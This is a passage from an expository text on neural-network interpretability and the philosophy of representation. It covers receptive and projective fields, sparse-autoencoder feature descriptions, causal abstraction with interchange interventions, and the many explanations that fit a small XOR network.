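For training, Sejnowski and Lehky generated 2,000 images of matte, parabolic surfaces that varied in curvature, direction, position and lighting. They left out sharp boundaries so shading was the only cue. They also assumed that light always comes from above and that both curvatures have the same sign, since otherwise a bump lit from one side can look like a hollow lit from the other. After each image, a learning algorithm adjusted the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs correlated with the correct values at 0.9 on average, and the network also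 gave good answers for new images. It was better at direction than at the amount of curvature, for which it had too few output units.

Training did not specify what the hidden units should respond to, but most of them developed an elongated region that excited them next to one that inhibited them, like the "simple cells" of the visual cortex. Training runs that began from different random weights always gave similar patterns. The output units resembled another kind of cortical cell, which responds to a bar at the right angle anywhere within a certain area and responds less if the bar is too long.

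### Why a unit for shading responds to bars

A simplified unit shows why this is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the unit looks at three neighbouring strips of an image and gives them the weights −1, 2 and −1, which is the second difference with its sign reversed. Here is its response to three sets of brightness values:

- a bright bar on a dark background (10, 50, 10): −10 + 100 − 10 = 80
- a rounded column, brightest in the middle (40, 50, 40): −40 + 100 − 40 = 20
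- a surface that gets steadily brighter (40, 50, 60): −40 + 100 − 60 = 0

An experimenter who tried all three would find that the bar works best and would probably call the unit a bar detector. But the weaker response is the one that helps tell a column from a flat wall. *Qualitative shape from shading*, a recent paper on human vision, makes a similar point about real neurons, which we can also think of as detectors of *luminance curvature*, a change in how quickly brightness varies from place to place.

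Sejnowski and Lehky note that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. These cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and gradual shading. If the cells are edge detectors, as is usually assumed, it is unclear what the weaker responses are for, but a network that computes curvature can use them.

### What drives a unit and what it affects

A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the image, and the pattern of light within it, that drives the unit. Lehky and Sejnowski introduced the term *projective field* for a neuron's connections to neurons at later stages of processing. In their network, a hidden unit's receptive field comes from its input weights, and its projective field consists of its weights to the 24 output units.

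The projective fields revealed three kinds of hidden unit. Some units affected the columns of the output layer differently but the rows in much the same way, so they provided information about the direction of greatest curvature. Others affected the rows differently and helped determine whether the surface was convex or concave. A few had circular receptive fields and distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller.

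Suppose two hidden units have exactly the same receptive field, a bright vertical bar with dark sides. One excites every output unit that prefers a certain direction of curvature. The other inhibits all the output units for convex surfaces, whatever direction they prefer. An experimenter who recorded only their responses to images would call both vertical bar detectors. An experimenter who also looked at their effects on the output units would say that the first helps estimate the direction of curvature and the second helps determine whether the surface is convex or concave.

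Lehky and Sejnowski conclude that it is difficult to work out what a neuron does from its receptive field alone. Similarly, if the same input tuning can occur in a system that finds edges and in one that estimates curvature, the tuning doesn't determine which of the two a unit represents. This is a stronger result than the one we got by moving Marr's filter from the eye to the ear, because edges and curvature are both visual here and the units developed their tuning through learning.

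But the argument also applies to the projective field. Sejnowski and Lehky could interpret a hidden unit's effects because they had chosen the correct outputs themselves, so they already knew what each output unit stood for. Nobody tells us what the brain's cells stand for. A cortical cell's projective field consists of more cells, and to interpret those we have to trace their effects in turn, until we reach something like a hand closing around a cup.

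### Whether "edge" is wrong or only incomplete

Suppose we show the trained network a flat card with a bright stripe painted down the middle. Some hidden units respond strongly, and the outputs may well match those for a curved surface, since the network has no way to indicate a stripe. The hidden units have misrepresented the card if they represent curvature, but not if they represent bars.

A task-based realist such as Shea has good reason to choose curvature. Training stabilised the network's success at giving curvatures, and the units' correlation with curvature explains that success. Their response to edges can't explain it, because the training images contained no sharp edges. "Edge" is therefore the wrong content for these units, even though edges drive them. But, as with the frog, the task doesn't settle which of the remaining candidates is right, the curvature of the surface or the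 more proximal curvature of the luminance. Shea would presumably choose the surface because the correct outputs were about surfaces, and Neander could choose the luminance because the units respond to it.

For Egan, "curvature" is a good gloss here because we want to know how the network recovers shape, and "edge" would be a better one if someone put the same hidden units into a machine for finding outlines. She can accept everything Lehky and Sejnowski say about projective fields, since it concerns causal facts. She can also point out that the outputs are about curvature only because two modellers decided to compare them with curvatures. The realist's best reply is that this decision shaped every weight in the network, and that Shea's task functions can come from learning or design.

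The realist's answer for the network doesn't apply to the cat's cortex. Lehky and Sejnowski's result shows that cortical cells with these receptive fields need not be edge detectors. But the cells' resemblance to the network's units isn't evidence that they recover shape from shading either, since their argument was that the same tuning fits both functions. Sejnowski and Lehky propose testing cortical cells with shaded surfaces. We would learn more about the cells' receptive fields that way, but by Sejnowski and Lehky's own reasoning we would still need to find out what the cells affect.

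A cortical cell may also contribute both to finding outlines and to judging shape, in which case "edge" and "curvature" are both incomplete labels. Shea concedes, about an early visual signal in the frog, that a state with many uses is a better candidate for a modest content. For the cortical cell, that would be something like "a bright strip between darker ones". So the shading task gives a realist a reason to reject the edge label only when we know that the unit has no other task, as is the case in the network but probably not in the cat.

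### Describing language-model features from both ends

People who study language models have the same problem with far more units. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, chosen from a list of many thousands. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have another language model summarise what they have in common. The label in effect describes the feature's receptive field.

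*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two that start from the output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every *token* (a word or part of a word), and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes random text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In one example, a feature is most active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

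They tested the descriptions on thousands of features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model used a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, a judge model saw three sets of text, produced by amplifying the feature and two others, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features from Google's Gemma-2 2B, the results were:

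| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| activating text | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| activating text and tokens changed by amplification | 67% | 61.9% |

The two output-based methods on their own scored 56.5% and 54.9% on the output test. So the usual labels contain some information about what a feature does, but less than labels that reflect its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was more general or the two covered different aspects of the feature.

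The output methods can even help with "dead" features, which seem to have no receptive field because no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions and token lists to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the model and 9.1% in another.

Whether a feature's inputs or its outputs are more informative seems to depend on the layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and identified the tokens that each feature's direction most favours. A feature's input score is high if those tokens activate it, and its output score is high if amplifying it makes the model likely to produce them. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way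 round, and features in between scored low on both.

One early feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it a little had no noticeable effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Arad and colleagues class this as an input feature that is no good for steering the model. But its effect is also evidence for the input label, because the later layers, its consumers, use the state as a sign that the last word was "primary", and "school" is a sensible next word. We would miss this if we labelled the feature "school" after the word it produces.

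Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as a pair of directions, one that reads from the model's activations and one that writes to them, which is close to Lehky and Sejnowski's distinction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reading directions of many early features matched a coherent group of tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the layers. The share of writing directions that matched such a group rose from nearly zero at the start to over 50% at the end. Liu and Deng then switched off features whose writing directions matched a coherent group, in Llama and a Gemma model. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features whose writing directions did not match one. They also note that a feature can affect which earlier words the model attends to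 without favouring any token, so a list of words may leave out its main effect.

A feature's effects can also vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the token scores. The changes rarely lay along a single direction. Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these usually still spanned several directions. The effects of features associated with following a pattern in the prompt were mostly scattered.

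In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged", and later repeats the string. The correct continuation is "enlarged" again. A feature that helps with this should favour "enlarged" here and some other word in the next prompt, so no list of favoured words would describe it. The label "copies whatever came next last time" would describe it, but to arrive at that label we need to know the task as well as the inputs and outputs. We also need to know that the feature does the copying. Hoang and colleagues looked for such features among those active just before the model's correct answers, but a feature can be active then while other parts of the model do the copying.

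## A network that judges whether two relations are the same

To show that a feature does the copying in a language model, we need to match parts of the model with the steps of a procedure we already understand. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain what a system computes using *causal abstraction*, a mapping under which changes to the system and changes to a simpler algorithm have corresponding effects. They then ask whether a state's place in the computation can give the state its content. Their main example is a network that judges whether two relations are the same.

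In this section, "task" means the input-output function, together with the rule that makes an answer right or wrong.

### A relation between relations

The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, since both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a circle followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, since both pairs differ. The answer is "no" for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. Researchers call this task *hierarchical equality*.

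According to Geiger and colleagues, humans and chimpanzees can do the task, though chimpanzees and two-year-olds need some help from symbols. Other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that such tasks require a mind that works with symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise in the right way.

The obvious procedure is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the results. We can write it as three XNOR gates, each of which gives 1 if its two inputs are the same. Let A₁ and A₂ be the shapes (0 for a diamond, 1 for a circle) and A₃ and A₄ the faces (0 for a frown, 1 for a smile):

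- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

But the task doesn't require this procedure. With only two shapes and two expressions, C is 1 exactly when the total number of circles and smiling faces is even. Someone could get all 16 cases right by counting, without comparing one face with the other. So we can't infer from a perfect score whether anything inside the system represents that the two faces match.

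### Swapping values between two inputs

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the three-gate algorithm. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, then two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Each unit's nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer is:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

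If the shapes match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the shapes differ, one of these units is 1 and the other is 0. The sum h₁ + h₂, which we can call a, is therefore 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches. The sum h₃ + h₄, or b, does the same for the second pair. The units of the next layer have the values ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output unit gives them the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. Before the final ReLU, the output is

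|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Output before the last ReLU | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

The last ReLU turns −1.98 into 0, so only a positive output means "not the same relation". The minus signs are necessary because with weights of +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of this network, whose output has the same two negative terms.

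To match the network with the algorithm, we map h₁ and h₂ together to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ together to B₂. Each B is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 if they aren't. This mapping gives the right values for every input, but that only shows a correlation. We also want to know whether h₃ and h₄ do in the network what B₂ does in the algorithm.

An *interchange intervention* tests this. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace the values of some units with the values they have for another input, the source. Then we do the same to the algorithm and compare the answers.

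Suppose the base input is two diamonds, a smile and a frown. Its h₃ and h₄ are 1 and 0, and the network outputs "no". The source input is a diamond, a circle and two frowns. Its h₃ and h₄ are both 0, and the network again outputs "no". If we put the source's zeros into the base run, a and b are both 0, and the network outputs "yes". The algorithm also outputs "yes" when we change B₂ from 0 to 1 and leave B₁ at 1. Both inputs normally produce "no", so the swap hasn't simply copied the source's output into the base.

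The test can also fail. Suppose we had mapped B₂ to h₃ alone, and the faces in the base were a frown followed by a smile. Then h₃ is 0 in both the base and the source, so swapping it changes nothing, and the network still answers "no" when the algorithm answers "yes".

An algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of a network if we can sort the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and perhaps some left over, so that interventions on these groups always have matching effects. If i is an intervention on the network, τ maps the network's values to the algorithm's values, and ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm, the condition is

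τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Changing the network and then describing the outcome in the algorithm's terms must give the same result as changing the algorithm directly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used three shapes in their larger version, which gives 81 possible inputs. Swapping one of the two middle variables allows 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both, each from a different source, allows 531,441. They checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree.

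They also show that every such mapping consists of three operations: ignoring some units (here, the second hidden layer), merging others into a single variable (h₃ with h₄), and merging some of the values (the states 1, 0 and 0, 1 both become "differ"). We merged values in Shagrir's circuit when we grouped medium voltage with high or with low. Both groupings satisfy the condition, so causal abstraction doesn't determine whether his circuit computes AND or OR. But it rules out some procedures that give the right answers. For example, the hand-built network can't be counting circles and smiles, because two smiles and two frowns produce the same values in its hidden layers.

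### How the middle step gets its content

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so that x₃ and x₄ represent the expressions of the two faces and the output represents "yes" or "no". They then ask whether B₂ meets Harding's criteria of information, use and misrepresentation.

The value of B₂ always corresponds to whether the faces match, and the last gate needs this information to give the right answer. B₂ can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to 0, the final answer will be wrong too, as long as B₁ is correct. B₂ therefore represents whether the two faces have the same expression. Since h₃ and h₄ together play B₂'s role in the network, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the pair inherits B₂'s content.

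Neither h₃ nor h₄ could represent "these two differ" by itself, because h₃ is 1 only when the left face is smiling and the right one is frowning. Together, the two units also carry information about which face is smiling, but nothing later in the network can use it, because every unit in the next layer gives h₃ and h₄ the same weight. This is a good reason to say that together they represent "these two differ" and not "the left one is smiling and the right one isn't".

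We could swap the labels in B₁ and B₂ so that 1 stands for "differ", which would turn the first two gates into XOR and leave the last one as XNOR. The state in which h₃ and h₄ are both 0 would still occur when the faces match and would still have the same effects, so we would have no reason to give it a different content.

The causal role of h₃ and h₄ shows that they represent whether two things are the same, but not that those things are expressions. If we connected x₃ and x₄ to a device that detects the direction of arrows, h₃ and h₄ would represent whether two arrows point the same way. Any doubt about what the inputs represent also applies to h₃ and h₄. If x₃ and x₄ represent only the curve of a line and not a smile or a frown, then h₃ and h₄ represent only whether two curves match. Egan could accept all of this and say that the contents of the inputs are a gloss, in which case the content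 that h₃ and h₄ inherit is a gloss too.

### Rotating a trained network

The hand-built network is easy to read because its makers put each comparison in its own pair of units, but a trained network may not keep comparisons separate in this way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained networks on hierarchical equality to see whether they would learn the same algorithm. One network had 16 units in each hidden layer, and four random numbers stood for each object. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network made no errors, even on objects that were not in its training data.

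Training tends to spread information about several things over the same units. A search that gives each variable its own units can then fail even if the network does follow the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-unit network for AND:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the answers are always right. To test whether h₁ represents the first input, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h₁ with the source's. The algorithm now has two true inputs and answers "true". But the network adds h₁ = 0.60 from the source to h₂ = 0.94 from the base and gets 1.54, so it answers "false".

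The two units contain both inputs, rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair of values back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again, we get 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is 1.88, and the network correctly answers "true". Geiger, Harding and Icard use the term *translation* for redefining a system's variables like this before grouping them. The only general requirement is that the change is reversible.

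For the equality networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues let a learning procedure find the rotation, leaving the network's weights unchanged. They scored each mapping by its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network's answer agreed with the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 0.50. These are their best scores for the three-gate algorithm in the first hidden layer:

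| How the mapping picks out B₁ and B₂ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| a learned rotation | 1.00 |
| the groups of single units closest to that rotation | 0.73 |
| the best groups found by a direct search | 0.60 |

So the network did learn the algorithm, but its vehicles for the two comparisons are directions in activation space, not groups of units. The direct search tried only blocks of neighbouring units, because a full search of a 32-unit layer would have meant trying about 600 million groupings, so an untried group might have done better. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, choosing units one at a time instead, and mappings to single units still generally did worst.

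A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for B₁ alone in the 16-unit network, their highest score was 0.90, even though any rotation that isolates both B₁ and B₂ also isolates B₁.

They also tested whether the state for B₁ stores the two objects themselves, leaving a later layer to compare them. They looked for a second rotation, within the directions for B₁, that would isolate the identity of the first object. The score was about 0.51, no better than guessing.

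This test gave a different result for BERT, the language model from Harding's example. The researchers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". They found directions that perfectly matched an algorithm with the variable "the first word entails the second". But these directions split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. The directions were therefore a pair of word representations, and the perfect match alone would have led us to mistake them for a representation of entailment.

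### How much freedom to give the mapping

A powerful enough search might find an algorithm in a network that doesn't implement it. To check for this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks, which perform the task at chance. The rotation did no better than chance in small networks, but it did do better when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because larger layers contain more random structure for the search to exploit.

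Sutter and colleagues tried mappings that can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. The two comparisons were easy to find with rotations in the first hidden layer but not in the third. With the more flexible mappings, they appeared in every layer. The same kind of mapping reached more than 80 per cent even on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues also prove that if the mapping has no limits, almost any network implements any algorithm for its task. Whether and where we find the comparisons therefore depends on which mappings we allow.

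Restricting mappings to simple ones helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough. In its hypothetical example, someone adds a neuron that responds to the subject's gender to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and has no effect on anything. Suppose that another direction controls the verb, giving "is" below 0 and "are" above 0, and that its value is −0.5 for both singular subjects.

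We choose a direction halfway between the gender and number directions and swap the value along it from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence. The states differ by 2 in gender, and the swap moves the "man" state by 1 in gender and by 1 in number. It goes from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, though it never does in normal operation. The swap itself connected the gender direction, which carries the information, to the number direction, which affects the output.

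Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real language models, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, and proved that rotations can also produce them under stricter conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a direction that seemed to hold the 1 carried from the ones to the tens when adding two-digit numbers. Swapping its value changed the answer as it would in the algorithm. But when they removed the two dimensions that the mapping relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

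A state can therefore pass the swapping test without meeting the criterion of use. It would help to know whether removing the directions for B₁ and B₂ makes the equality network's performance collapse.

### A circuit that never compares the faces

Geiger and colleagues raise a related difficulty using a circuit simple enough to inspect completely. It has two middle variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ compares the shapes, as B₁ does, but nothing later in the circuit uses the result. D₂ takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step, perhaps by counting circles and smiles. The output copies D₂.

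We can translate this circuit into the three-gate algorithm by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be XNOR(D₁, D₂). If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smile and a frown, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the faces differ. The translation is reversible, since we can recover D₂ as XNOR(B₁, B₂).

Interventions match as well, but the ones the second circuit needs are strange. To set B₁ to 1 in the original algorithm, we only overwrite its value. In the second circuit, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also replace the gate for D₂ with one that compares only the two faces. If we allow such operations, the second circuit counts as an implementation of the first algorithm.

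It is hard to say what in this circuit could represent that the faces match. D₁ and D₂ together carry the information, but no part of the circuit compares them. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle would have to be the operation that puts the circuit into the relevant condition, and they think the criteria of information and use are still met. That stretches both terms. A vehicle is supposed to be a state that affects what the system does next, whereas replacing a gate is something an experimenter does to the system. On the ordinary understanding of use, the circuit doesn't represent that the faces match.

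Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the second circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the mapping to control the circuit. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed.

For example, suppose a child does well with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child follows the three-gate algorithm, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows, since B₂ can compare directions just as it compared expressions. A child who had learned to count circles and smiles would have no rule for arrows. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues conclude, the state corresponding to B₂ represents at most sameness within a limited domain. They also cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified with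 linear mappings in language models helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

The 16 original cases can't distinguish "the faces have the same expression" from "the number of smiles is even". Adding a third expression can, because a frown and a blank face differ but contain zero smiles, which is an even number. Extending the task therefore rules out contents that the original version allowed. However, we have to decide how far to extend it, and Geiger and colleagues accept that a good explanation depends on what we want to know.

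### When a mistake counts as misrepresentation

So far the networks have followed the algorithm perfectly. Suppose another network follows it except that it treats one pair of different objects as it treats matching pairs, and so gives a wrong answer. It seems natural to say that this network misrepresents the two objects as the same.

But the network is described exactly by a slightly different algorithm, whose middle variable is 1 for matching pairs and also for the one odd pair. If the network's state represents this condition, the state is accurate, and the answer is wrong only because the condition is a poor guide to the right answer. This is Fodor's problem about the dog and the horse in poor light, but in a system where we can inspect every weight. According to Geiger and colleagues, we can speak of misrepresentation here only if we prefer the simpler algorithm to the more exact one.

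They give two reasons for doing so. The larger system might tend to correct the wrong answer, so that the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Simpler algorithms might also be better in general for predicting what a system will do.

Simplicity is a good reason when the exact algorithm needs an arbitrary exception, such as "the same, or this cup with that spoon", but it doesn't always help. If h₄ in the hand-built network loses its connection to x₄, it is always 0, and the network treats a frown followed by a smile as a match, which gives the wrong answer in 4 of the 16 cases. The algorithm that exactly describes this damaged network has a middle step that gives 0 only for a smile followed by a frown, so it checks whether the right face is smiling if the left one is. This gate is no more complicated than XNOR.

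We would still say that the network is mistaken about the faces, because its makers designed it to compare them. Harding's test would locate the error in this state, because setting h₄ to 1 for a frown followed by a smile also corrects all four answers. But "correct" here means correct by the rule of hierarchical equality. If someone had built the identical network to apply the other rule to the faces, the same state would be accurate.

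## A small XOR network: how many explanations fit one task

We could call the damaged equality network's answer about the faces wrong only because we had settled which rule it was supposed to follow. But even when a network follows an agreed rule perfectly, we may not know what its middle states represent, because several procedures can produce the same answers. The logic gate XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is simple enough for us to count those procedures. In this section, "task" means the input-output function.

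### Two ways to work a staircase light

Many staircases have a light with one switch downstairs and another upstairs, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Let A be 1 if the downstairs switch is up, and B be 1 if the upstairs switch is up. One procedure checks whether at least one switch is up (A OR B) and whether at least one is down (A NAND B), and turns the light on if both are true. Another procedure checks whether only the downstairs switch is up (A AND NOT B) and whether only the upstairs switch is up (B AND NOT A), and turns the light on if either is true.

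| A | B | At least one up | Not both up | Only downstairs up | Only upstairs up | Light (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first procedure has the same middle values whichever switch is up, while the second has different middle values depending on which one it is. They also make different mistakes. Suppose both switches are down, but the light comes on because one middle value is 1 when it should be 0. A system following the first procedure has wrongly registered that some switch is up, while one following the second has wrongly registered that a particular switch is up. We know from the task that the light should be off, but not which of these mistakes the system has made.

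### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR and asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation of how it does so. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

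One strategy is to find the circuit first. A *circuit* is a part of the network that runs from the inputs to the output, and it is perfect if it still gives all the right answers when we remove everything else. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looking for a gate that fits. An interpretation of the circuit passes if every unit has a gate that fits. They found an average of 535.8 passing interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

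The other strategy is to fix the algorithm first. There are 56 formulas for XOR at a depth of three or less, built from AND, OR and negation. For a given formula, the researchers assigned its middle steps to groups of units and tested the assignment with the interchange interventions that we used on the equality network. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each formula. ("Minimal" means that they did not count a mapping if another one included it.)

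These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size, and we can work out from the list what they have in common. One unit in the second hidden layer has its lowest activation when exactly one input is 1, a higher one when both inputs are 0, and its highest when both are 1. The unit gives 1 whenever the inputs match if the threshold is 0.151, but only when both inputs are 1 if the threshold is 0.397. This is a real difference in content, and it arises in the same way as the choice between AND and OR in Shagrir's three-level circuit.

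Other differences in the list are much smaller. The same unit receives values from two earlier units, which we can read as "not both" and "neither". With the higher threshold, it fits two gates. One just negates "not both", and the other gives 1 only if "not both" and "neither" are both 0. These gates disagree only if "not both" is 0 and "neither" is 1, which never happens in normal operation because both inputs would have to be 1 and neither could be. If we treat gates as the same when they agree on all the values that occur, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

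We could also produce the impossible combination artificially and see which gate predicts the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more targeted interventions like this when several pathways in a network could each produce the same behaviour.

The 85 circuits need not contradict one another either. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can be redundant, with several groups of units that could each compute XOR alone. The explanations conflict only if each is meant to identify the one part that the network relies on.

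Fixing the algorithm first gave a more definite result for the second network. Only four of the 56 formulas passed, with 12 mappings in total. One was our first staircase procedure. Another uses "both" and "neither" in place of "not both" and "at least one", so it differs from the first only in which value we label 1. The remaining two work out the answer and then add a redundant check. None of the four has a step for "only the downstairs switch is up", so the interventions ruled out the second staircase procedure for this network, even though it solves the task and is short enough to be among the 56.

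### Bigger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they looked for circuits first, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 when they fixed the algorithm first. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true number of interpretations is higher, because in these networks they searched only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components.

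Training networks to compute more gates at once from the same two inputs had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but showed no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has fewer units to spare for each.

Changes to training helped less. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

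Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, to see whether the problem is confined to toy networks. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models answering ordinary questions. Tests of every subset of the groups of neurons that an explanation would normally cite showed that more than one group can be sufficient. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

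### What happens if any mapping is allowed

Méloux and colleagues assigned steps of an algorithm to units as they stood. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues consider what happens if we can first transform each layer's activations in any reversible way. They prove that a network then implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
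- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For the network to "implement" an algorithm here, the two only have to agree after every swap that uses values some input would produce, not after every conceivable intervention.

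The staircase light shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the four switch positions produce four different activation vectors in a hidden layer. The mapping turns each vector into a pair of entries, one for a middle step of the algorithm and one for everything else. Since the vectors differ, the mapping can always give the middle step its correct value, as a lookup table would. A swap can create a pair that doesn't occur in normal operation, and we can match this pair with any unused vector.

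For example, we might want to show that the network follows the second staircase procedure. We start with both switches down and set "only downstairs up" to 1. Under the procedure, the light should now come on, so we make the swap succeed by choosing a mapping that matches the new pair with a vector from which the network outputs 1.

The assumption that no layer loses information is essential. If a hidden layer has exactly the same activations whichever switch is up, no mapping can recover which switch it is, which rules out the second procedure. The hand-built equality network loses information in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, language models of the usual design almost certainly lose no information while their weights are still random.

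Their experiments suggest that people can find such mappings in practice, not just prove that they exist. As described above, flexible mappings reached more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy for hierarchical equality in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models, which had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one middle step, which records the order of the names. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size, even though none of these models could do the task.

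A network with random weights hasn't learned any procedure for choosing the right name, so the mapping must have supplied one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after this kind of false discovery. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper proposes comparing every result with what the same method finds in a randomised network. By this standard, a perfect score for a trained Pythia model is no evidence that it uses the algorithm if the same kind of mapping also gets a perfect score on the model before training.

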